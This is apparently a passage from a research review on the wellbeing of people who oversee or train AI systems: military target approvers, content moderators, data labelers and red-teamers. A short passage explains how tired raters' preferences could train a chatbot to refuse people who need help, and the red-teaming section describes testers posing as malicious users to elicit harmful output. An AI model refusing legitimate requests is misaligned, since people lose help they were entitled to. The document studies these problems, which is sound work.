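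In these accounts, some approvers found the work easy and some people near it did not. We can't tell from them whether the machine's recommendations caused either reaction. Grief, anger, exhaustion and orders from above were also present, and we have no comparable interviews with officers who approved targets chosen by human analysts. Officers who agree to speak to journalists may also be more troubled than those who refuse, or keener to explain themselves. One of Abraham's sources had personally authorised the bombing of "hundreds" of homes. If guilt comes later, that officer has many deaths to feel guilty about, but interviews from the first months of a war would be too early to detect it.

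### An experiment with simulated drones

An experiment can separate some of these influences, though with much lower stakes. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. When the video ended, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

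A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the AI never removed the correct action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated how morally responsible they, the AI and its developer were on a seven-point scale.

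| | One action available | Two, four or six actions available |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions in the first nine rounds | More | Fewer, with no significant difference between the three groups |
| Time to decide | Shorter | Longer, again with no significant difference |
| Own moral responsibility | Lower | Higher, again with no significant difference |
| Feeling of having caused the outcome and understood the situation | Weaker | Stronger |

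The group with one action did better because the AI had already removed every wrong answer. Its members were in effect approving or rejecting the AI's only proposal, and they rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions. They also felt less responsible, as the theory of moral distance predicts. Having two options instead of six made no detectable difference, so what mattered was whether people had any choice at all. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups. The paper's abstract reports no significant difference in ratings of the AI's responsibility either, but its results section reports one between the groups with one option and six.

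People who could only say yes or no to a single proposal had less influence, and their lower ratings reflect that, not an excuse or a failure of conscience. The high ratings in the other groups are more surprising, because no action available in the last round could have saved the drone. People who have several useless options may take on blame for an outcome they couldn't have prevented. This looks like a moral crumple zone in which overseers blame themselves. But these participants had also made more mistakes in earlier rounds, and some may have been thinking of those when they answered.

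Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit the effect by adding pseudo-choices, which look real but can't change anything. The overseer would then feel responsible without being able to prevent harm. This might look like better oversight to the organisation, but it would combine the worst parts of both predictions for the overseer.

The experiment does not test the other half of the moral distance argument, that people who feel less responsible also check less. The AI made no mistake that a careful participant could have caught, so the groups cannot be compared on how many errors they caught. The experiment also measured responsibility but not distress. Participants gave their ratings minutes after a simulated parcel drone crashed, and nobody was hurt.

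### Felt agency under orders and with machine advice

Some psychologists look for indirect signs of felt agency, the sense of causing an event oneself, rather than asking people how responsible they feel. When people voluntarily press a key and a tone follows, they tend to underestimate the time between the two, an effect called intentional binding. A longer estimate suggests that the action felt less like the person's own.

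Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), used this method with pairs of volunteers. One could take money from the other or give them a painful electric shock, sometimes by free choice and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. People judged the gap between key press and tone to be longer when they acted on orders, even though the harm and the movement were the same. Under orders, their brains also responded less to the tone. This suggests that "I was only following orders" may partly describe how such an action feels, as well as being an excuse.

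Automation can have a similar effect. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. The more the autopilot did, the weaker the binding was and the less control participants said they had.

The study closest to military approval is *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), by Salatino, Prével and colleagues. Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI, or with a cautious one. The AI's advice swayed their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets rated themselves as less responsible when they worked with either AI, but their implicit sense of agency, measured by time estimates, was stronger in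 the difficult cases.

So the two measures of agency need not change together. Perhaps people can deny responsibility for a decision that still feels like their own, which could plausibly lead to guilt later. The time estimates are weak evidence for this, because psychologists dispute whether binding measures agency or only the perception that one event caused another. None of these experiments followed anyone long enough to see whether guilt appeared.

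### When do approvers defer, and when do they resist?

Moral distance can weaken scrutiny only if approvers accept what the machine recommends, and many legal scholars expect that they will. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that cognitive bias and speed can distort oversight of targeting, and that the systems may displace meaningful human involvement. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, replies that people often assert without evidence that automation bias affects targeting, and that they neglect algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

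Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested this in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a real military targeting system and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on information from either the AI system or human intelligence officers. They approved more strikes when the information came from humans, and the gap was particularly clear when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

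This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to AI, but not that they judge its recommendations well. Approving fewer strikes means they reject recommendations more readily (a lower criterion), but not necessarily that they are better at telling good ones from bad (higher sensitivity). According to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the paper also found that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, B.'s faith in a cold machine was only half justified, because the person who approves its choices may still be angry.

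Kahn and colleagues used a task with right answers. In 2025, they asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, based on three features such as the shape of the tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. An AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

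On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those trials include ones where the advice was right. When it was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but no adjustment can rule out other differences between officer cadets and the public.

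The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. The paper describes limiting the analysis to trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it analyses 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, close to the roughly 524 and 1,560 that the design would produce without that restriction. If the count includes trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, it treats people who kept a correct answer as having rejected good advice.

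Neither experiment resembles the conditions that B. described. The participants made a handful of decisions, knew that researchers were watching, and had no superior shouting for more. Taken together with the Lavender accounts, they suggest when to expect each response:

- **Deference** is likelier when the system has a reputation for accuracy. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly gone through extensive testing. Lavender's 90% score could have worked in the same way.
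- **Aversion** is likelier when a decision would visibly hurt bystanders and the system gives few reasons, as in *Black Box Warfare*. Being able to check the answer should also make it easier to resist bad advice.
- **Orders** can override both. If B.'s account is right, the army told officers to treat Lavender's output almost as a command, so a quick approval says little about how far they trusted the machine. Kahn and colleagues likewise distinguish automation bias from procedures that tell people to trust a system more than it deserves.

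Repetition probably matters too, and the later evidence on missed errors in long sessions is relevant here. An officer who would hesitate over one strike with high collateral damage may not hesitate over the fortieth. Aversion alone isn't a safeguard. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from its combat system.

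### Felt responsibility is not moral injury

None of the studies of AI recommendations discussed here measured moral injury. *Don't blame me* asked about responsibility, the agency experiments used time estimates and ratings, and the two military experiments recorded decisions. A US Air Force study did measure moral injury in drone personnel, but in relation to combat events rather than approving an AI system's proposals.

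Felt responsibility is a poor measure of moral injury, because an approver can feel fully responsible for a strike and be proud of it, or insist that the machine decided and still have a moral injury from taking part. The experiments make it fairly likely that approvers feel less responsible at the time, at least when they have no real alternative. To find out whether the relief lasts, researchers would have to give the Moral Injury Outcome Scale to people who approved AI recommendations and to people who approved human ones, then repeat it after they had learned what their decisions led to.

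## How badly are content moderators affected, and is the content the only cause?

Content moderators may watch killings and child abuse every day, but their decisions usually determine only whether a post stays online. An officer who approves targets from a list, by contrast, may never see the strikes. Like the evidence on drone crews, the evidence on moderators comes from a comparable job rather than from AI oversight itself.

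### Ten to thirty seconds per post

Moderators review queues of posts that software or users have flagged. Some queues contain one kind of harmful material. Spence, Harrison and colleagues (2023) explain in *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* that other queues mix it with harmless posts, so moderators don't know what they will see next. They cite reports of up to 1,000 items a day and an accuracy target above 95%. Spence and DeMarco (2025) say in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* that each decision takes about 10 to 30 seconds. At that pace, 1,000 items take about three to eight hours.

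When few posts break the rules, a moderator who removes nothing can score well on the accuracy target, as they can on the share of correct decisions. The target also counts leaving abuse online and deleting a harmless joke as equal mistakes.

Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Content Exposure* that moderators take posts down and also produce training data for automated moderation. A careless decision could therefore train the software to repeat the mistake.

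Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had reviewed child sexual abuse material, and most had heard nothing more about the cases they passed on. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023), which apparently draws on the same interviews, describes intrusive thoughts about the material, avoidance of children, cynicism and detachment. Interviews with 11 volunteers can identify these harms, but surveys are needed to estimate how common they are.

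### Two surveys of distress

*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent attempts to measure moderators' wellbeing and little agreement on what to measure. The surveys that are easiest to compare use the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about distress in the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total above 10 counts as clinical, and 25 or more as severe.

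*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an anonymous survey advertised through professional networks and social media. Of the 213 moderators who started it, 188 completed the CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, and 167 finished the whole survey. About 53% had clinical levels of distress, and only 6.9% were in the healthy range. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored higher on both the CORE-10 and a scale of secondary trauma than those who saw it less than once a month.

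Nobody knows how many moderators saw the advertisement and ignored it, and traumatised people may have been more likely to respond. Spence and DeMarco therefore repeated the survey at one international company that moderates content in the entertainment industry, where 160 of roughly 200 moderators took part. They were younger than the first group, more often men, and mostly based in Asia. They averaged less than two years in the job, compared with more than four in the first survey.

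Distress was less common at the company than in the first survey, but the size of the difference depends on the version of the paper. In the first survey, 34.6% of respondents had moderate to severe distress and 47.6% scored 13 points or more, a level associated with depression. Spence and DeMarco's preprint of February 2025 gave nearly the same shares for the company, 33.8% and 46.3%. The article published that April gives 24.4% and 33.75% for the same 160 people, so the replication is less exact than the preprint suggested. The published results are the ones to use, though the article's abstract slightly overstates the share with moderate to severe distress as "over a quarter".

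The high response rate makes it unlikely that only traumatised people answered. But staff received the link from colleagues in the company's trust and safety teams, and some may have played down their symptoms even though the survey was anonymous. A company that allows researchers to survey its moderators may also treat them better than most companies do. This one had a wellbeing service designed for them.

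Spence and DeMarco again found more distress with more frequent exposure, but the pattern looks more like a step than the dose–response effect they describe. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher than everyone else, while those who saw it weekly or monthly scored about the same as those who saw it less often.

### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used separate questionnaires for PTSD and depression with 166 moderators at international contractors, recruited mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Of these, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the one for depression. The paper also gives a figure of about half for likely PTSD, but that covers only the 90 people who reported a qualifying traumatic event.

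The same team gave 19 moderators in the Seattle area both a questionnaire and a clinical interview. Five had probable PTSD by questionnaire, but the trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The gap resembles the one between surveys and medical records for drone crews, except that the interviews counted moderators whether or not they had sought treatment. Questionnaires probably overstate PTSD among moderators too. With only 19 people, though, the true rate by interview could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter.

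Gauthier and colleagues compared these moderators with 26 data labelers and technical support workers who had similar incomes and education. The two groups' questionnaire scores for PTSD and depression did not differ significantly. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as worse, but they apparently rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had experienced one through their work, compared with only one person in the other group, so this procedure would have produced some of the difference.

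The interviews are more informative about depression. Three moderators and nobody in the comparison group had a current mood disorder. Moderators were about twice as likely to have had major depression in the past, though the depression may have begun before they took the job. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly in depression scores or mood disorders.

### Moderators in Africa

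Abdelkadir and colleagues found much more distress when they surveyed 134 moderators from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them. On the CORE-10, 74 moderators (55%) had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, including 48 in the severe range. The average score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 at the company Spence and DeMarco studied.

| Study | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spence, Bifulco and colleagues | 188 anonymous volunteers, many in Europe | 53% above the clinical cut-off for distress |
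| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 staff at one company | 24.4% with moderate or worse distress |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166 moderators at contractors | 25.9% with probable PTSD and 48.5% with probable depression, by questionnaire |
| Gauthier and colleagues, United States | 19 moderators near Seattle | PTSD in 26.3% by questionnaire and 5.3% by interview |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 current and former moderators in Africa | 55% with moderate-to-severe or severe distress |

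The difference between 55% and 24.4% understates the gap, because the African study counts scores as "moderate-to-severe" from about 20 points, while Spence and DeMarco seem to count them from 15.

The studies also use different averages for the general population. Abdelkadir and colleagues put the average score at 9.9, while Spence and DeMarco cite a study of 535 adults that found 4.7. The company's moderators look ordinary compared with the first figure but clearly distressed compared with the second. The African moderators' scores are far above both.

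However, 55% is not an estimate for all moderators in Africa. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through online groups of moderators, with help from members, and acknowledge that union groups were involved. People who join such groups may be angrier or more distressed than other moderators, but secrecy agreements and fear of retaliation may have kept some badly affected people away. The research team included former moderators, who helped it gain trust but had a personal stake in the subject.

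In the paper's best-known comparison, 78% of Meta moderators were in the two highest categories of distress, compared with 47% of TikTok moderators. The TikTok figure matches the share among former TikTok moderators (16 of 34). It can't cover all 78 people who worked on TikTok, because 47% of them would be about 37 people, and adding the 38 from Meta would give 75, one more than the number in those categories in the whole sample. Including current TikTok moderators (14 of 44) lowers the TikTok share to 38%.

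All 49 Meta moderators were also former staff. The researchers did not recruit current ones because Meta had moved the work to a secret site, where participants might have come under scrutiny. Most of the former Meta moderators had stopped in 2023, when their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, laid off about 260 people. Most of the former TikTok moderators left in 2024 or 2025. Differences between the two groups could therefore reflect how long ago people left and how they lost their jobs, as well as the platform they worked on.

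When Abdelkadir and colleagues adjusted for several other factors, the platform made no significant difference. But one of those factors was whether people used drugs or medication for their mental health, which nearly half of the Meta moderators did. If the work on Meta caused the distress that led to this use, adjusting for it would hide some of the harm. The study therefore leaves open whether Meta's work was worse.

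The comparison of former and current moderators is easier to interpret because it includes only TikTok staff. Former moderators averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10, and current moderators averaged 17.2. Former moderators also reported lower wellbeing, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Abdelkadir and colleagues see this as evidence of lasting trauma, and some of the interviews support that view. Jelani, a former Meta moderator, still had flashbacks, feared blood and had become overprotective of a young daughter. Pauline, another former Meta moderator, had reviewed many videos of violence against women and no longer went for evening walks or used Uber.

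Two other explanations are plausible. The most distressed people may have been the first to quit. Unemployment may also cause some of the distress, since former moderators who had found other work scored about 4 points lower than those who hadn't. Scores did not fall measurably with the number of months since people stopped, so time alone didn't seem to reduce their distress. Whatever the reason, a survey of current staff would have missed the worst-affected people, as surveys of serving drone crews may do.

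### The lawsuits

In September 2018 a former moderator filed a complaint against Facebook in California. The company settled in May 2020 and agreed to pay $52 million to moderators. The agreement covered about 11,250 moderators in the United States, so it came to less than $5,000 each before legal fees. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the work had caused anyone's illness. The Hospitalist, an American medical publication, therefore overstates the outcome when it calls the settlement the first official recognition of the psychological toll of the work, as do Abdelkadir and colleagues when they write that a court awarded the money.

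Moderators in Kenya got nothing from it. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes Sama as the middleman that handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. After the 2023 layoffs, former moderators sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi over their dismissal and the harm to their health.

The Guardian reported in December 2024 that more than 140 content moderators involved in a lawsuit had PTSD. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had examined 144 of the 185 claimants, all volunteers, for the case. He diagnosed PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depression in every one. The PTSD was severe or extremely severe in 81%, or about 117 people, though reports often say it was severe in all 144. Most had left the job at least a year earlier.

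A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence than a questionnaire, and these results strongly suggest that many of the claimants were seriously ill. They don't show how common such illness is among moderators, because claimants with the worst symptoms are probably the most likely to volunteer for a medical report. They also can't separate the effect of the videos from the effect of losing a job in a foreign country. Some moderators may also have had trauma before they started the work. Abdelkadir and colleagues' interviewees said that recruiters did not check applicants' mental health and sometimes advertised the work as "customer service" or "translation".

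Meta and Sama declined to discuss the claims while the case was in court. Meta told the Guardian that its contracts require outsourcing companies to provide counselling, round-the-clock support at work and access to private healthcare, and that moderators earn more than the local industry standard. It also pointed to tools that blur images and mute sound. Meta had earlier argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal let the case proceed.

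The dispute was still going on in November 2026. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, treats who is accountable as unresolved. Other claims include a suit for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (roughly $28 million), which Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One claimant accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not comply. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, describes more than 100 former workers who want someone held accountable for their working conditions.

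Kenya's government may not be neutral. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. That article concerns a different lawsuit, over posts that allegedly led to a killing, but the government has the same interest in the moderators' cases.

### The images or the job?

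Some of the harm clearly comes from the content. Moderators have intrusive memories of particular images, and low pay can't explain why someone who reviews child abuse material starts to avoid children. In all three CORE-10 surveys, moderators who were exposed to distressing content more often reported more distress.

It is hard to say how much of the distress the content explains. In Spence, Bifulco and colleagues' survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant once the analysis included whether moderators talked to colleagues about distressing material, whether they got feedback on how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks. The researchers conclude that supportive colleagues and feedback reduce the effect of the content. That may be true, but the analysis doesn't show it, because moderators who see the worst material may also work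 in the worst-run teams, and distressed people may withdraw from colleagues or feel guiltier about breaks. Testing this would mean checking whether exposure does less harm to people with good support than to people without it.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the number of hours moderators spent on distressing content each day did not predict their PTSD or depression scores. They rightly warn against concluding that exposure is harmless. Most of the moderators spent only a few hours a day on it, perhaps because employers limited it, so the researchers could not compare light exposure with very heavy exposure.

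By a rough estimate, more frequent exposure to distressing content would explain less than half of the 11-point gap in distress between the African moderators and the company's staff. About 66% of the African moderators saw such content several times a day, while 29% of the company's staff saw it at least daily. In the African study, each step up a seven-step scale of exposure went with 0.9 more points of distress, so going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 5 points. But the estimate counts only how often people saw distressing content, and the African moderators may have seen worse things each time. Differences in recruitment could also explain part of the gap.

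The rest could come from working conditions. The best evidence for this is Abdelkadir and colleagues' interviews. Many moderators had moved to Kenya or elsewhere for the job on short-term work permits, which expired while their employers failed to obtain longer ones. Badru, a current TikTok moderator, said police officers who stopped him in the street asked for money unless he showed an identity card. "When I see a police officer, my heart will fail," he said. Without valid permits, moderators also couldn't safely visit their families. This fear is unrelated to violent videos, but it applies only to migrants.

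Low pay and job insecurity affect more people. Interviewees said they struggled to pay rent and could not afford a counsellor outside the company. Contract moderators in richer countries can have the same problem. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes one who had inadequate health insurance and asked full-time colleagues to help her pay for a psychiatrist. One interviewee in the African study said colleagues were given two days' notice that their contracts would not be renewed. Jobs are even less secure when the employer depends on a single client. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports another round of job losses in April 2026, though these workers were probably data labelers, not moderators.

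Constant monitoring adds pressure. Bogale, who moderates for TikTok, might finish the 20 reported videos assigned for an hour and then have to keep refreshing an empty queue, because managers warned anyone whose "utilization rate" fell too low. Several moderators also believed that counsellors passed on what they heard to management. In surveys at Spence and DeMarco's company, staff who worried about the confidentiality of its wellbeing service were more distressed, and distress was more strongly linked to this worry than to exposure to the content. But people who already feel unwell may have more reason to worry about who finds out.

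Secrecy agreements may harm moderators by cutting them off from people who could comfort them. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their work had worse symptoms of PTSD and depression. The American sample did not show this, and withdrawal from other people can itself be a symptom of either condition. Many moderators would keep quiet even without an agreement. Zeyneb, a former TikTok moderator, said others would judge her for watching such material, and some moderators who reviewed child abuse were afraid of traumatising their friends. Often moderators can talk only to colleagues who have seen the same things.

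The strongest hint that the content isn't the only cause comes from 89 people at Spence and DeMarco's company who had moved from customer support into moderation. Half said their wellbeing had improved. The changes were self-reported, and many of these moderators may rarely have seen anything terrible. But if disturbing content were all that mattered, such a move should almost never improve wellbeing.

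Content is probably the main cause of intrusive memories and other trauma symptoms, while pay, monitoring and job insecurity contribute a good deal to general distress. In Gauthier and colleagues' two samples, a worse workplace culture was associated with more depression but not with more PTSD, which is consistent with this view. This conclusion is still a judgement, because none of these surveys measured people before they became moderators or compared the same content under different working conditions.

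## What happens to the people who label data and test AI systems, and to the labels they produce?

Moderators' decisions sometimes become training data for AI. Data labelers produce such data all day, for example by outlining objects in photographs or rating a chatbot's answers. Many people do both jobs. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers, of whom 120 had labeled data and 67 had moderated content. Labelers rarely work at an approval gate, so the evidence here again comes from a comparable job.

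### How a label becomes a rule

One of the two main ways a developer can use labels to teach a chatbot what to refuse is to build a filter. Workers mark thousands of texts as acceptable or unacceptable, and a program learns to label new texts the way the workers labeled similar ones. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI relied partly on outsourced workers in Kenya, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic.

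The other way is to collect ratings. A worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A separate model learns to give every answer a score r, so that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the chance to about 88%. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If tired raters habitually prefer a flat refusal to a careful answer about suicide, the chatbot will learn to refuse people who need help.

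One wrong label among thousands rarely matters. Suppose three labelers judge each text and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and a system trained on those labels learns the mistakes. Bad working conditions therefore do the most damage when they lead many labelers to make the same mistakes. Mistakes in the labels used for testing may let an unsafe system pass.

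Even the layout of a task can have this effect. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They found offensive language in 40.0% of tweets when both questions were on one screen, but in 33.8% in one version that split the questions over two screens. A filter trained on the second set of labels would probably let more offensive language through.

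### What do we know about harm to labelers?

Most of the evidence is testimony. An AFP report from October 2025, carried by CTV News, describes Kenyan labelers who prepare crime scene images so that an AI system can learn to write autopsy reports. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, said that to outline wounds, they have to "zoom into the wounds of dead people", and that nobody provided mental health support. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*, which also covers the association, reports that workers look at horrific content for hours with little support.

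In *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024) argue that labeling hate speech is harder on people than moderating it because labeling takes longer and demands closer attention. Tracing a wound in a photograph, for example, takes longer than deciding whether to delete the photograph. Their argument is plausible, but they have no measurements to support it. They reviewed existing literature, found no research on annotators' wellbeing, and couldn't conduct in-depth interviews because they lacked ethics approval.

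In 2026 the Guardian reported on women in India who watch abusive material to train AI and describe going "blank". Blankness could be a symptom of trauma, a sign of disengagement, or just a way to get through the shift, and we can't tell which from a newspaper interview. BehanBox, an Indian news site, reports that data work attracts educated women with the promise of flexible hours at home, and that generative AI has often increased their exposure to violent content.

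Workers have also investigated their own conditions. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany chose their own research questions and studied their workplaces with colleagues. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, reports complaints from US data workers about time pressure, inadequate training and the lack of mental health protections. Such projects are good at finding problems because colleagues may tell each other things they would hide from an employer or an academic. However, they are a poor guide to how common the problems are, since people with grievances are more likely to take part.

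Wilson and colleagues' survey, from December 2025, covered 134 workers, of whom 89 had some exposure to graphic content and 60 saw it daily. Those with more exposure didn't earn more. The most common salary was $200–300 a month, compared with a Kenyan average of $540. But the researchers recruited the workers through a workers' collective's messaging channel, half of them also moderated content, and none of the ten questions measured symptoms.

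The only figures from validated scales come from the 26 data labelers and technical support workers whom Gauthier and colleagues compared with moderators near Seattle. Eight of the 26 (31%) scored above the cut-off for depression, and none had PTSD in a clinical interview. We can learn almost nothing from these figures about the people in AFP's report, because the study doesn't separate labelers from support staff, it included only people who didn't expect distressing content, and over half of the group earned at least $90,000 a year.

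Nobody knows what share of labelers have PTSD, depression or burnout. The rates among moderators may be a rough guide for labelers who see the same kinds of images for similar pay, but not for people who label trees in images for self-driving cars. The workforce is also changing. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates who now train AI systems. Insecure work may be their main source of strain.

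### When the tester has to write the abuse

Red-teamers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses before the public does. They repeatedly pose as malicious users, try to make the system produce something harmful, and document the result. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that this is riskier in some ways than content moderation. A red-teamer may have to adopt a white supremacist's point of view and coded language to find out whether the system will write a racist post, whereas a moderator only has to recognise one.

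The paper presents no new data on red-teamers. It cites interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which red-teamers described moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. It also quotes an essay by Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done red-teaming and expected to remember one dead face "for way too long".

The paper uses evidence from other occupations to argue that taking part is worse than watching. American veterans who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than those who hadn't, even after researchers adjusted for their exposure to violence. But red-teamers, unlike those veterans, know they haven't hurt anyone.

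The paper answers this objection by citing a 2006 experiment in which Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience with a virtual woman in place of the supposed victim. Participants who had to give her electric shocks showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text, as many chatbots do. Stress during an experiment is also very different from having nightmares months later. So the experiment makes lasting harm to red-teamers more believable but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

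Moral injury also depends on what people think they are doing. A tester who writes a request for child abuse material may feel contaminated by it, or proud of closing a gap that a real abuser would have used. When Anthropic asked its red-teamers about their wellbeing, they said they felt positive about the tasks. Perhaps those tasks were milder, or the testers had more choice. We have no prevalence figures for this group either.

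People without the title of red-teamer do similar work. In American lawsuits against the labeling company Scale AI, workers said they had to talk to a chatbot about topics such as "How to poison a person?"

### Why workers often get no warning

Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop at any time. Elsewhere, the person who designs the task may decide alone whether to warn workers. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and 7 from universities. Most had used crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where strangers do short tasks for pay.

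Some designers didn't think their material would upset anyone. One assumed that crowd workers had already seen similar material, since they were "not getting new revelations about how the internet works". Others believed they had given a warning when they had only hinted at one. One listed keywords such as "toxicity", and another mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was.

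A more considered reason for not warning workers was the fear that a warning would spoil the data. People told that they are about to read biased job adverts may see bias everywhere. One designer therefore preferred telling workers that the task was collecting opinions about a computer system. Another needed workers who were still sensitive to the material, in effect the people it was most likely to upset, and so chose not to use Prolific's filter for people who had agreed to sensitive tasks.

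Warnings and screening can also shrink the pool of workers and delay a project, and little happens to designers who skip them. One designer said there would be "no consequences" at their company. All the academics said that ethics boards had exempted their research from the stricter rules on human subjects.

Designers may never learn that they misjudged a task's effect on workers. On one platform, workers who quit a task early didn't see the feedback form, so those who found the task unbearable were the least likely to say so. They could also lose their pay by quitting. One designer had stopped asking for feedback because he or she believed workers exaggerate. Another changed their view of a task after a worker wrote that it had given him PTSD.

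These designers volunteered to talk about sensitive tasks, so they may be more careful than most. Nearly all were in the United States, and the study covers crowdsourcing platforms rather than outsourcing companies. But secrecy about the work also occurs outside platforms, as with the moderators who were recruited through adverts for "customer service".

It is unclear whether warnings damage the data. One designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, which suggests that inadequate warnings can damage it too. Designers could find out fairly easily by showing a warning to a random half of their workers, all of whom had already agreed to sensitive tasks, and comparing the two groups' labels.

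### Do bad conditions produce bad labels?

The most detailed evidence on labeling over time comes from Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, sorted about 3,500 tweets into five categories, such as positive, negative and neutral, in seven batches over roughly ten weeks. The tweets were not chosen to be distressing.

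The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, κ = (P − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), where P is the share of pairs of labels that match and k is the number of categories. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected from random labeling. κ fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five categories, the share of matching pairs fell from about 94% to 68%. The average κ over the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by the usual standard, so reporting only the average would have hidden the decline.

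Fatigue is one possible explanation. Two of the three students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as working on autopilot. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. But labels drawn at random in the proportions of the final dataset would average runs of about 1.6, so the longer runs may only mean that later batches contained more tweets of one kind.

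Speed didn't explain the decline. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the speedup came early, while agreement was still high. The students also spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others. This doesn't rule out haste as a cause in other settings, because these students set their own pace and had no quota.

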